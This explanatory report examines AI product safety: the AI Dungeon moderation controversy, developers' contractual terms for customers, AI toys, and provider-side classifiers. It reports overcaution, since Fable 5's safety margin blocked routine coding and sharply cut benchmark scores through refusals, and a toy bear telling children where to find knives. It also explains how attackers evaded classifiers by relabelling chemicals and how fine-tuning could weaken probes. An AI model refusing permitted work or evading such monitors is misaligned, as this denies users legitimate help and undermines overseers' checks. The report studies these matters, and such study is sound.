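Players created too many adventures for a company of 20 people to review easily. A security researcher had broken into the game's systems that month and downloaded several hundred thousand adventures created over four days. In a sample of 188,000 of them, 31% contained words that suggested sexual content. Nobody published a figure for the share involving minors. The sample alone implies that players created at least 47,000 adventures a day, so a filter that flagged 1% of them would have sent at least 470 a day to Latitude's staff. The 1% is an assumption,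 but a workload of that size helps to explain why Latitude let the software ban people automatically. Latitude later admitted that some of those bans were wrong.

### Did the training stories contain such material?

Some players protested that Latitude had punished them for text the model wrote. This is plausible because the game sends the model the recent story again on every turn, including the model's own earlier sentences, so a filter that scans the incoming request also scans the model's writing. An anonymous commenter on Techdirt's article described automatic suspensions that happened this way.

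Latitude conceded the point. It also said that players had examined the stories it used for fine-tuning and found "unsafe data". It removed the material and trained a new model. This is good evidence, because the company was admitting a fault against its own interest. The phrase "unsafe data" is vague, but it appears in an apology about sexual content involving children and about players whom Latitude had banned for text they did not write, so its meaning is fairly clear. Latitude does not say how many stories were affected.

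There is also weaker evidence that material from the tuning stories appeared in ordinary games. According to the fan-edited wiki TV Tropes, characters such as "Count Grey" kept turning up in unrelated adventures. This became a running joke, which stopped being funny in 2021 when somebody read the stories used for tuning. An anonymous wiki entry would not carry much weight alone, but this one fits with Latitude's admission and suggests how players could encounter such material without asking for it.

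Latitude's other claim is that OpenAI's base model also contained unsafe data, which is why the game kept producing such text after the retraining. There is less evidence for this claim. Latitude did not say how it had found out, it apparently had no access to GPT-3's training data, and it was by then explaining a quarrel with a former main supplier. The claim is still fairly likely. OpenAI had trained its models on billions of words from the web, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI showed that five language models, some of them from OpenAI, could all produce toxic text when prompted with passages from the web.

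It is therefore unknown how much of the unprompted content came from the tuning and how much from GPT-3 itself. Someone could have settled this by giving the same openings to GPT-3 before tuning, after tuning, and after tuning on the cleaned stories, then comparing how often such content appeared. If OpenAI or Latitude did this, neither published the results. The case does show that Latitude made an ordinary mistake in not reading its training file closely enough, and that nobody at OpenAI caught it in several weeks of joint work.

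### Who paid

Latitude lost subscribers, and the game's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8 out of 5, fell to 2.6 within about three weeks. A rival, NovelAI, gathered more than 6,000 people on its chat server within days, before it had a working product. It planned to use GPT-Neo, an open model that OpenAI did not control.

The players lost more, and most of them had done nothing wrong. Some lost their accounts over text the model had written. Others lost a private space they valued. One player wrote that the game had helped them deal with childhood sexual abuse, and compared the new system to discovering a hidden camera in the bedroom.

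Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* says that about 100 excerpts from players' stories appeared on the message board 4chan in late May 2021. The source was a contractor working for a firm that labelled data for OpenAI's effort to detect sexual text involving children. Latitude says that OpenAI had passed on the stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission. The contractor also claimed to have details that could identify one player, though these never became public. Players learned of the leak late, partly on the advice of Latitude's lawyers and partly because OpenAI had to approve Latitude's announcements at the time. Players had no contract with OpenAI for the game, so they had not agreed to anything that would lead them to expect its contractors to read their stories.

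OpenAI faced few visible consequences. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, condemned the content in a statement, and the company stopped sending samples to the labelling firm.

Accounts of the affair tend to blame players. *Incident 402* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, describes players in its title as manipulating the game, and it names Latitude as the party harmed. The entry's automatic classification gives the AI as the main cause and the outcome as unintentional. Each of these descriptions is true of some players, so a single label for the incident hides the difference between those who sought the material out and those who came across it while trying to do something else, such as ride a dragon. *The Ethics of AI in Games* (2023) criticises Latitude for moderation that made players responsible for text they had written jointly with its software.

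### Where the blocked requests went

After the April filter failed, OpenAI required Latitude to use OpenAI's filtering technology as well. The companies agreed on a new arrangement in mid-August 2021, according to a Latitude announcement quoted by Techdirt. Until then, a player whose input tripped OpenAI's filter could not continue. Under the new arrangement, Latitude sent flagged requests to its own models, which wrote the next passage but were slower to reply. That month, Latitude also stopped having people read players' stories.

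For most players this was an improvement. OpenAI's filter covered far more than sexual content involving children, and someone writing a sword fight or a love scene between adults no longer risked a warning or a ban. Latitude's rules still prohibited the content that had started the dispute.

For that content, however, the arrangement shifted the exposure more than it reduced it. It protected OpenAI, whose model no longer continued the stories that its filter caught. But whether players got a continuation from another model now depended on Latitude's filter, whose first version had let some of the worst material through. OpenAI could still see the requests its filter caught, but Latitude's model wrote the replies, which the monitoring system that had uncovered the problem could not see. Neither company published how many requests it rerouted or how the second model responded, so the net effect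 is unknown.

The 2020 measure against back-door access had also sent certain requests to a different model. Switching to a weaker model may hinder a would-be poisoner, but almost any language model can write an abusive story.

Latitude later replaced OpenAI as its main supplier with the Israeli company AI21 Labs, whose promotional account, *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022), gives cost and OpenAI's restrictions on violence as the reasons. According to Latitude's *What content is not allowed on AI Dungeon?*, its system stops the model from generating sexual content that exploits children but does not penalise the player. Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?* adds that staff read players' inputs only with permission or when a player submits them as feedback. These rules protect innocent players far better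 than the 2021 rules did, but a person who keeps trying faces no consequence beyond the block, so prevention depends on how reliable the block is.

Services with fewer restrictions have since appeared. Fortune interviewed the founder of Chub, a role-play site with sexualised child characters, who said he does not moderate users' prompts. Kost (2025) reported in *Security Flaw in AI Chatbots Exposes Explicit User Fantasies* that the security firm UpGuard collected 24 hours of conversations leaking from badly configured role-play chatbots and found several scenarios of child sexual abuse. Neither investigation traced these services' users back to AI Dungeon.

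## Do model developers' terms protect a customer's users?

OpenAI put pressure on AI Dungeon's maker, Latitude, which had accepted its terms and had no other supplier, and never dealt with the players directly. Model developers still govern end users indirectly. Their terms set out what the customer must do, and end users benefit only if the customer does it or the developer finds out that it hasn't.

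### What the customer answers for

OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 makes the customer responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what end users do through the customer's application. The customer must not let end users break the law, breach OpenAI's policies or get around its safety measures. The customer is also solely responsible for judging whether the model's answers are accurate and suit its purpose. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, a newer version took effect on 1 January 2026. It probably keeps the duties concerning end users, because they appear word for word in OpenAI's agreement for US federal buyers, which the government approved on 30 April 2026.

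On paper, Anthropic goes further by applying its *Usage Policy* directly to anyone who submits text to its models, including people who use another company's product built on Claude. A user of such a product can therefore be subject to a policy they have never seen. In practice, Anthropic works through the customer, as OpenAI does. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer is responsible for all activity under its account and must cooperate when Anthropic asks it to verify its identity or explain how it uses the model.

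Neither agreement obliges the customer to copy the developer's rules into its own terms of service. OpenAI has a similar requirement for Prompt-to-Voice, which makes synthetic voices. Its *Service terms* (2026) require the customer to make its end users disclose that the speech is AI-generated. Anthropic requires the customer to give its users one general warning, that factual statements may be false and should be checked independently. The invented health company could meet that duty with small print under the chat box, but the father would still read the adult dose.

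Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) make the customer responsible for the content it generates and for how anyone it shares that content with uses it. These terms apply to the Gemini API, Google's service for software developers, and expressly exclude direct use of Google Cloud. A company that tunes Gemini through Google Cloud does so under a separate contract, so the Gemini API terms' rules on children and medicine, the strictest of any compared here, do not apply to it.

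Amazon and Microsoft, as cloud hosts, have their own terms. A company that uses Claude through a host therefore has two sets of rules to read and two companies that can cut off its access.

### Children

OpenAI's agreement forbids the customer to let minors use the service without a parent or guardian's consent. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, also bar customers from exposing minors to graphic sexual, violent or self-harm content, encouraging them to diet unhealthily, or engaging them in sexual or violent role-play. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) presents these bans as clarifications of existing protections.

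In March 2026, OpenAI also released safety policies for teenagers, written as prompts that customers can adapt. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) lists the subjects they cover, including dangerous challenges, harmful body ideals and romantic role-play. OpenAI described the policies as a starting point that doesn't guarantee safety, and it does not share some of its internal safeguards.

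Anthropic allows products for minors on conditions, but its wording leaves unclear which safeguards are compulsory. Its guidelines say organisations that serve minors "should" adopt age verification, content filters, monitoring and educational material. Anthropic may also supply a system prompt written for child safety, and it audits these organisations periodically. If an organisation hasn't adopted the safeguards and has a high rate of violations, Anthropic may ask it to adopt them. It may suspend or close the account if the organisation ignores the request or the violations continue. Yet Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* describes the same safeguards as required.

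Google has the simplest rule, which bars anyone from using the Gemini API in a service that is aimed at people under 18 or that they are likely to use. The ban clearly covers a talking toy, however well designed. But teenagers also use recipe sites and shop help desks, so a literal reading would cover a large share of public products. Google is unlikely to enforce the rule that widely, so customers have to guess which products it will act against.

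### Disclosure and high-risk advice

Anthropic requires every consumer-facing chatbot to tell people that they are talking to an AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. OpenAI's usage policies have no such general requirement, but they ban deceit and impersonation and forbid customers to imply that the AI holds professional credentials. A chatbot might therefore break OpenAI's rules if it is called "Nurse Amy" but not if it is called "Amy".

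Anthropic has the most exact rule on advice that could hurt someone. A qualified person with the authority to change a medical recommendation must review it before it reaches the individual who might rely on it, and the rule explicitly covers doses. The individual must also be told that AI helped produce the advice. Anthropic applies similar requirements to legal advice, personal investment recommendations, credit, insurance, hiring and several other fields. Its earlier *Usage policy update* limited these high-risk requirements to consumer-facing uses, but the current policy covers anyone who uses Claude to advise or make decisions about an individual in these fields.

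OpenAI forbids customers to offer tools that give tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". It also requires human review before software takes high-stakes actions in areas such as medicine, housing and credit. OpenAI doesn't define "appropriate involvement". A doctor who read each answer would surely count, and a company might argue that a doctor who approved the training transcripts would too.

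The Gemini API terms ban medical advice and clinical use outright. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers its generative AI more broadly, prohibits automated decisions made without human supervision that materially harm a person's rights in healthcare and other fields. Refusing someone treatment would be such a decision, but the rule probably doesn't cover a wrong dose, which is bad advice rather than a decision.

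The health company's service would have trouble under all of these rules except, perhaps, the last. In the example, the developer accepted the service because it had a disclaimer and an emergency number. Anthropic's current policy would require much more. Suppose users ask what a particular patient should do in one in ten of the 100,000 daily conversations, and a pharmacist needs three minutes to read and approve each answer. The reviews would take 500 hours a day, which is more than 60 pharmacists could do in eight-hour shifts. The company would have to shrink the service, limit it to general information or break the rule.

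A company would probably rely on Anthropic's exemption for general information, which covers explanations that do not apply to an individual's circumstances. "How much fever medicine can a four-year-old take?" seems general, while "My son is four and has a fever, so how much should I give him?" is a request for a recommendation, although the correct figure may be the same. The company could instruct its model to answer only general questions, but fine-tuning on the nurses' transcripts would work against that instruction, because the nurses advised individual callers and the model learns to do the same.

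| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End users' conduct | Customer is responsible for it | Customer is responsible for it, and the Usage Policy also covers end users | Customer is responsible for how people it shares output with use it |
| Telling users that they face an AI | No general duty in the usage policies | Required for consumer-facing chatbots | No general duty in the additional terms |
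| Minors | Parental consent, plus bans on harmful content | Allowed with additional safeguards | Banned if the service is aimed at them or they are likely to use it |
| Medical advice | Licensed professional must have "appropriate involvement" | Qualified person must review it first | Banned |
| Extra duties towards end users if the model is fine-tuned | None | None | None |
| Developer covers the customer's losses | Intellectual property claims only | Intellectual property claims only | Outside the additional terms |
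| Customer covers the developer's losses | Claims about its application, its content or a breach | Claims about inputs, the customer's data or a breach | Outside the additional terms |

### What changes when the customer fine-tunes

Under developers' terms, a customer has much the same duties towards its users whether or not it fine-tunes the model. It must judge whether answers are suitable in both cases, but after fine-tuning it doesn't have to repeat its safety tests, tell users that it has altered the model, or report how often the new version refuses requests. The developer may run its own tests on the tuned model, as OpenAI does.

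When developers' terms address fine-tuning, they mostly deal with copyright. OpenAI promises to cover a customer's losses if someone claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property. The promise doesn't apply if the customer had no right to the fine-tuning files behind that output, or if the customer or its end users disabled or ignored relevant safety features. OpenAI's earlier *Business Terms* excluded claims that arose from fine-tuning by anyone other than OpenAI. The services agreement that replaced them excludes "modification" by anyone else, without naming fine-tuning. A customer of OpenAI's tuning service supplies the examples, but OpenAI's computers do the training, so lawyers could argue about whether the customer or OpenAI modified the model.

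Anthropic's promise likewise excludes claims arising from the customer's own modifications. Google's Gemini API terms treat tuning as a data question, letting Google keep the training content so that it can tune a replacement when it changes the models it supports. The terms also let Google review and approve applications that use less restrictive safety settings. However, customers choose those settings openly, whereas tuning can weaken a model's refusals without the customer choosing anything.

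### Who covers whose losses

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses when a third person brings a claim. Model developers and their customers indemnify each other, but for very different losses. OpenAI and Anthropic protect the customer against intellectual property claims. Neither has promised to cover the customer's losses if a person is poisoned, driven to self-harm or misled about a drug.

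The customer promises the developer broad protection against legal claims. Under OpenAI's agreement of May 2025, the customer must defend OpenAI against any third party's claim related to the customer's application, and pay the resulting damages and reasonable legal fees, whether or not the claim involves a breach of OpenAI's rules. Anthropic's version covers claims related to the inputs or other data that customers and their users provide, and to uses that violate its policies. A father's question is an input, and fine-tuning examples are data, so his claim would probably be covered. Anthropic exempts the customer to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement.

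Suppose the father sues both companies after his child is injured, and the health company has paid OpenAI $200,000 over the past year. If a court orders OpenAI to pay him $2 million, the health company owes OpenAI that sum plus legal costs as the agreement is worded, because the general cap on liability doesn't apply to indemnities. If the health company instead sues OpenAI over the quality of the model, OpenAI's liability is normally capped at the past year's fees of $200,000.

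The arrangement's main merit is that it gives the customer a strong financial reason to be careful. That reason weakens if the customer is small. A firm with $100,000 in the bank can promise to cover a $2 million loss, but it can't pay it. The indemnity, if a court honours it, settles only how the two companies divide the cost. It gives the father no additional claim against either company.

Some buyers get different terms. OpenAI's agreement for federal agencies leaves out the customer's indemnity, probably because US law restricts agencies from making open-ended promises to pay. It also lifts the cap on liability for personal injury or death caused by the supplier's negligence, but keeps the clauses that make the customer responsible for its end users.

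### Rights that the end user does not have

OpenAI and its customer agree that their contract isn't intended to benefit third parties and gives them no right to sue under it. An end user therefore can't enforce the health company's promise about licensed professionals, and only OpenAI can, even though OpenAI wrote that rule to protect people like her. She may still have a claim under the company's own terms or under negligence law.

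A user may not know whom to alert. Anthropic invites people to report harmful output, but under its policy a customer's chatbot must disclose that it is an AI and doesn't have to name Claude or Anthropic. Someone who gets a dangerous answer from a chatbot called "Amy" can complain to the company that runs it, but that company has a commercial interest in the complaint going no further.

Developers' terms can also hinder outsiders who look for safety failures. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic forbids attempts to push its models into harmful output without prior authorisation. Developers have good reason for these rules, since an attacker who is caught could always claim to be a researcher. But the rules may discourage the people most likely to discover that a customer's product is unsafe. A consumer group that buys a product in a shop has signed nothing with the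 developer, but it accepts these terms if it opens a developer account to investigate.

The remaining protection is the developer's own monitoring. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes both automated systems and human review, and OpenAI and Anthropic also monitor use. Monitoring is better at finding forbidden content than at finding a missing safeguard. A developer can scan an answer for a bomb recipe but can't tell from the text whether a pharmacist approved the answer before it appeared, or whether a parent consented.

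### Suspension

When a developer discovers a breach, its usual sanction is to suspend the customer. OpenAI may suspend a customer that violates the agreement or OpenAI's policies, if the law requires it, or if use of the service creates a credible risk of harm. It promises to make reasonable efforts to warn the customer first and, in an emergency, to keep the suspension narrow. Anthropic needs only to reasonably believe that the customer or any of its users is breaking the rules.

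Read literally, Anthropic's terms would let it shut down the health service because one husband asked about poison. That would be absurd, and it would cut off every other patient. Developers therefore have good reason to suspend customers only for flagrant or repeated breaches, which leaves them without a proportionate response to a company that never hired the pharmacists.

OpenAI's agreement also lets it ask the customer to suspend a single end user's account, or suspend the account itself if the customer is slow. This suits a firm whose employees each have an account with OpenAI's workplace version of ChatGPT. But visitors to the health company's open website have no accounts with OpenAI, and perhaps none with the company either. If the company blocked the husband's browser, he could return on his phone.

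Suspending a customer also happens after the harm and doesn't compensate the people harmed. It protects later users only if the customer stops operating or returns with a safer product, and a suspended customer can look for another supplier. OpenAI's agreement allows it to share information about abusive content after a suspension when reasonably necessary to protect a third party, but OpenAI has no duty to warn other developers.

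### AI toys

Public tests of these sanctions have involved talking toys. In November 2025 PIRG, an American consumer group, reported on Kumma, a teddy bear that FoloToy sold with an OpenAI model inside. The bear told PIRG's testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual practices with them. Nobody showed that FoloToy had fine-tuned the model, so the case is evidence about enforcement, not fine-tuning.

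OpenAI suspended FoloToy after PIRG's report. FoloToy took the bear off sale, carried out what it described as a safety review, and was selling the bear again by the end of the month. Accounts differ on which model the bear then used. If it used another developer's model, OpenAI's suspension remained in force but did not keep the toy away from children. If it used an OpenAI model, either the review had satisfied OpenAI or FoloToy had regained access some other way.

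The case shows that a developer will act quickly against a customer when the evidence is public. The evidence came from a consumer group, which bought a toy, talked to it at length and published the conversations. OpenAI's rules had been in place throughout, but they did not keep the bear out of the shops.

A second toy showed that a developer can't always suspend the company behind a product, because that company may not be its customer. In December 2025 Ars Technica reported on a talking rabbit from the company Alilo, which sellers advertised as using an OpenAI model. OpenAI told the publication that it had no direct relationship with Alilo. The model may have come through another company that was an OpenAI customer, or the advertising may have been wrong. There is no evidence that anyone had fine-tuned the model.

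OpenAI's agreement already forbade customers to resell access to their accounts or trade in API keys. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has also required prior review and approval for any business that lets third parties reach its models directly. This would cover a firm that passes raw access on to toy makers, but building the models into an application does not by itself trigger the requirement. A supplier that sells toy makers a finished voice system might fit either description, although the toy would sound the same to a child in both cases.

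In March 2026, PIRG tested how sign-up works at five model developers. A developer can most easily find out that a customer plans to put a model in a toy by asking at sign-up. OpenAI used to review customers' applications, according to the history attached to its usage policies. It loosened that review in October 2022 so that customers no longer had to wait for approval before launching. In November 2022 it stopped requiring them to register their applications and said it would look for violations with automated and manual monitoring instead. A customer can therefore open an account, write a toy bear's personality into a prompt and start selling the bear without telling OpenAI what the product is.

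Application review would not fully protect users. OpenAI had reviewed AI Dungeon closely and still missed what was happening in it for months. Reviewing every product would also be slow and expensive now that so many companies build on these models, and most of their products are harmless. But reviewing only a few categories, such as products for children, would involve far fewer companies, and it would catch toy makers that disclose what they make.

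### Do the rules bind every customer?

OpenAI answered criticism over the toys by saying that its rules apply to every company that builds on its models and that it acts against those that break them. This reply has considerable merit. FoloToy lost its access within days. Anthropic audits organisations that serve minors, and it can demand information from a customer before anyone has been hurt. The terms also let developers legally cut off a customer without having to prove negligence in court. Most companies want to keep their supplier, so many will follow the rules unprompted.

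The rules do not bind every customer equally. OpenAI may grant particular partners exceptions to its usage policies, case by case and with conditions. Federal agencies have negotiated an agreement under which OpenAI can't suspend them merely for violating its policies; it has to show a legal requirement or an emergency. Different versions of the rules can also apply to different customers at the same time. Anthropic's updates normally take effect for everyone after 30 days. Under OpenAI's agreement of May 2025, however, a customer that has signed an individual order keeps the policies that applied when it signed, generally until it renews. If the 2026 agreement kept that clause, a toy maker that signed a three-year order in September 2026 would not have to follow November's new wording on children until 2029.

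## What can the model developer see and block while the product is running?

A developer's terms depend on the customer keeping its promises, but the developer can also check the traffic itself. A customer that buys access to GPT-5 or Claude doesn't receive a copy of the model. The developer or a cloud host runs the model that answers each end user's question, and whoever runs it can scan both the question and the answer, even if the customer has no safeguards of its own.

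### How a classifier scans a live conversation

A provider-side classifier does this scanning. It is a program separate from the model, and it can stop an answer that it scores as harmful. Anthropic calls its own "constitutional classifiers" because it trains them on example conversations generated from a constitution, a written set of rules about what Claude may help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons.

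The first version of Anthropic's classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), checked questions and answers separately, and attackers learned to exploit this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some attackers told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked like cooking instructions to a classifier that checked it without the question. The newer system checks the answer together with the question while the model is still writing, and can cut the answer off partway.

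Running a second language model over every word is expensive, so the newer system starts with a cheaper check called a linear probe. As a model writes, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe turns that list into a single score:

score = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, and W and b are numbers that Anthropic sets by training the probe on harmful and harmless conversations. The function σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1, so the score serves as an estimated probability of harm. The system averages the score over recent tokens, which keeps one odd word from triggering it. On an open Google model with 27 billion weights, such a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

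When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier that Anthropic made by fine-tuning its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Anthropic ran this system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026. Out of every 100,000 requests, the probe sent about 5,500 to the classifier, and the whole system flagged about 50 for refusal.

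### Why fine-tuning leaves most of this intact

Training on a customer's file changes the weights of that customer's copy of the model, but not the weights of the separate classifier. A classifier that reads only text will therefore give the same score to the same words, whether they came from the original model or from a copy that refuses half as often. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers guarding two different Claude models because they held that the strength of the classifier largely determines how well the whole system resists attack.

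The probe is an exception because its input comes from inside the model it monitors. If fine-tuning shifts the activations by Δψ while W stays fixed, the sum inside the brackets changes by W · Δψ, a change whose size and direction nobody chose. If the sum falls, a harmful exchange may never reach the separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 as Anthropic had trained them, so their results do not show how a probe would perform on a customer's fine-tuned copy.

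A developer could retrain the probe for every tuned model, or drop the probe and screen all traffic with a small separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues built a system of the second kind, and it needed about eight times as much computing as the one with the probe. Fine-tuning the model does not change a separate classifier, but the classifier can still misjudge the answers of a model that has learned an unusual way of responding. Llama Guard, for example, marked meaningless single letters as unsafe.

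It is also unclear which fine-tuned models the newest classifiers cover. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for customers, describes live classifiers "for GPT-5 and forward", but OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers mostly use GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The guide also says that OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, but for details it refers customers to the test before release. OpenAI monitors use of its older models too, but its guides don't make clear whether it scans them as closely as GPT-5.

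### How much they catch, and how often they are wrong

A classifier can miss something harmful or flag something harmless, and moving its threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common. Anthropic has published figures for both errors.

| System | Fields covered | Harmful content | Harmless content |
|---|---|---|---|
| First constitutional classifiers (2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
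| Successor (2026) | The same | One serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts | At most 0.05% of requests refused |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, copying of the model's abilities | 5.4% of automated hacking attempts succeeded | Classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Same safeguards, updated | Flagged every harmful example in Anthropic's own hacking test | Fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch |

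The figures for harmful content come mostly from people or programs trying hard to evade the classifier, so they understate how well it works against someone who simply asks. SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, reported that Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive hacking task when nobody tried to evade them. The 5.4% figure came from an automated attacker that could take 400 turns and rewind whenever the system blocked it. The same attacker succeeded 56.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model with lighter safeguards.

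The successor's result is encouraging but rests on only one serious weakness found in testing. Cunningham and colleagues counted a weakness as serious if a single method of attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Testers found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older design and one in 198,000 attempts on the new one. At the older design's rate, they would be expected to find three or four in that many attempts. If the new design were no better, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or fewer.

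Some of the apparent drop in false alarms also comes from how the older design was tested. The 0.38-point figure came from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The new architecture's clearest gain is that it needs only about 3.5% of the computing.

With Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately accepted many more false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier blocks in case some are not. After Amazon researchers found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more routine coding and debugging. An outside test reported in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*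 indicates how much refusals affect scientific questions. On a set of graduate-level questions, Fable 5 scored 93%, but only 56% if each refusal counted as a wrong answer.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the company's safeguards may flag legitimate security work. It predicts that they will affect "only a small portion of traffic" but gives no figure.

### What the classifiers do not look for

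These systems guard against rare disasters, chiefly attacks with biological or chemical weapons and large-scale hacking. OpenAI's additional checks cover biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's hacking classifiers do not cover fraud, scams or general financial crime, although its other classifiers block some of this. Most people whom a weakened model could harm will never ask about any of these subjects.

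Bad medical advice is the clearest gap. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its biology classifier diverted nearly every biology question to a less capable model, including ordinary questions about symptoms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these diversions by about 85%, and that people should now have far less trouble with everyday health questions. This helps patients, but it also means that the classifier lets a question about fever medicine through without any check on whether the answer is right. The father got the correct dose for an adult, but the patient was a child, and a classifier trained to detect weapons work isn't designed to catch that mistake.

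The husband's question about an undetectable heart drug is closer to what the classifier covers. In August, Anthropic still listed toxicology among the subjects that Fable 5 passes to a different Claude model, so the classifier might catch his question. But Anthropic designed the classifier to stop people making biological weapons, and its published error rates do not cover a domestic poisoning with a prescription drug.

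Sexual content that reaches minors raises a similar difficulty, because whether the text is harmful depends on who is reading it. A love scene that would be lawful fiction for an adult may be a serious failure in a homework app. The developer sees the text but usually doesn't know the reader's age, which only the customer can find out. OpenAI offers customers a free moderation tool, which scores text and images for harmful content, but does not require them to use it. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* notes that the tool's category for sexual content involving minors works only on text, and that the tool does not replace software built to detect images of child abuse.

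Developers work on these everyday harms, but some of that work protects only their own apps. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic found that it handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and that it could do better on parts of child safety. Anthropic largely fixed both problems by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 again reports that safety instructions in claude.ai's prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. Customers that build on these models write their own system prompts, so their users don't benefit from such instructions unless the customer adds them.

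### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI has published more detail about what happens after a flag than about how flagging works. For example, a customer might run a public chatbot on GPT-5, and one of its users might ask something that OpenAI's system scores as risky.

The mildest response is a delay. Normally an answer appears word by word as the model writes it, but if OpenAI suspects a particular user, it may hold back the whole answer while it runs further checks. The user sees the answer if it passes and nothing if it fails. OpenAI suggests that customers show a loading symbol during these pauses.

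If OpenAI is highly confident that an end user has broken its policies, it blocks that user's safety identifier, a code that the customer attaches to each request so that OpenAI can tell end users apart without knowing their names. Every later request with that code returns an error. OpenAI states that it cannot currently unblock an individual code, so a code blocked by mistake stays blocked.

OpenAI also counts risky requests across the whole organisation. If they repeatedly reach a high level, OpenAI returns an error and emails the customer a warning. If they continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it ends the organisation's access to GPT-5, and the chatbot stops working for all its users.

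The procedure for cybersecurity is somewhat gentler. OpenAI may suspend access temporarily, and a customer that wants it back before seven days have passed can contact support. If the customer sends a separate code for each user, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review. If the customer sends no codes, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation, which gives customers a strong reason to send them.

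End users have little part in disputing a block. OpenAI asks people who dispute one to supply the exact message, the model, the time and, where possible, the request's reference number. The customer holds most of this information. A patient wrongly blocked on the health company's website may see only that the chat has stopped answering, so she depends on the company to notice and complain for her.

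### What a safety identifier can and cannot do

A safety identifier is only as reliable as the customer's knowledge of its users. OpenAI recommends sending one but does not require it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises customers to scramble each user's email address or username into a code, or to send a code for the visit if the user has not logged in. On the health company's open website, the husband would get a new code with each visit, so blocking the code from one visit would not block him on the next.

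Requiring people to log in would help, though a blocked person can open another account. OpenAI warns customers to prevent this, and its guide suggests linking accounts to an existing email or social media login, or asking for a credit card or identity document. These measures are also recommendations, and asking for identification would drive away some of the people who most need a health advice line, such as a teenager worried about pregnancy.

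OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta accept such codes, according to *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, a guide from Vercel, a company that passes customers' requests on to many different models. The codes also reach OpenAI's models on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, and Anthropic's on Amazon's and Google's. The guide does not list Google's Gemini models, either because Google has no equivalent field or because Vercel does not pass the code to it. The omission matters because, by December 2026, Google was the main developer still expanding fine-tuning.

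A block also does not follow a person from one product to another, because two customers will normally give the same person different codes unless they scramble the same email address in the same way. Different codes are good for privacy, but they also let someone banned from one health chatbot start again on another, even if both run on the same model.

### When the developer keeps no records

Some customers have zero data retention, which means the developer does not keep their requests and answers. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want this because their data is confidential, and the health company would have good reason to ask for it too. A classifier can still scan each exchange as it happens, since that requires no storage, but the developer can no longer connect one exchange with another.

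Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from an OpenAI executive. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each question could come from a conscientious engineer, but together they may be preparation for an attack. The husband could likewise spread his question over several visits, each of which looks like curiosity. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) confirms that the company's existing checks for these customers assess each interaction separately.

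The developer can still see and block some misuse. Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results even when it does not store the conversations, so it can count how often a customer's traffic triggers them. OpenAI's cybersecurity checks apply extra blocking to individual requests from these customers, and OpenAI also limits a user or an organisation that passes certain thresholds. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* reports another exception, which lets OpenAI keep images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that people can review and report them.

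In 2026 the two companies tried different ways of recovering the missing context. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, including on cloud hosts. In a risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic acknowledged that customers would probably dislike the rule and that it might lose business. OpenAI instead announced Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the text. The data stays on the customer's systems, or with OpenAI under encryption keys that the customer controls.

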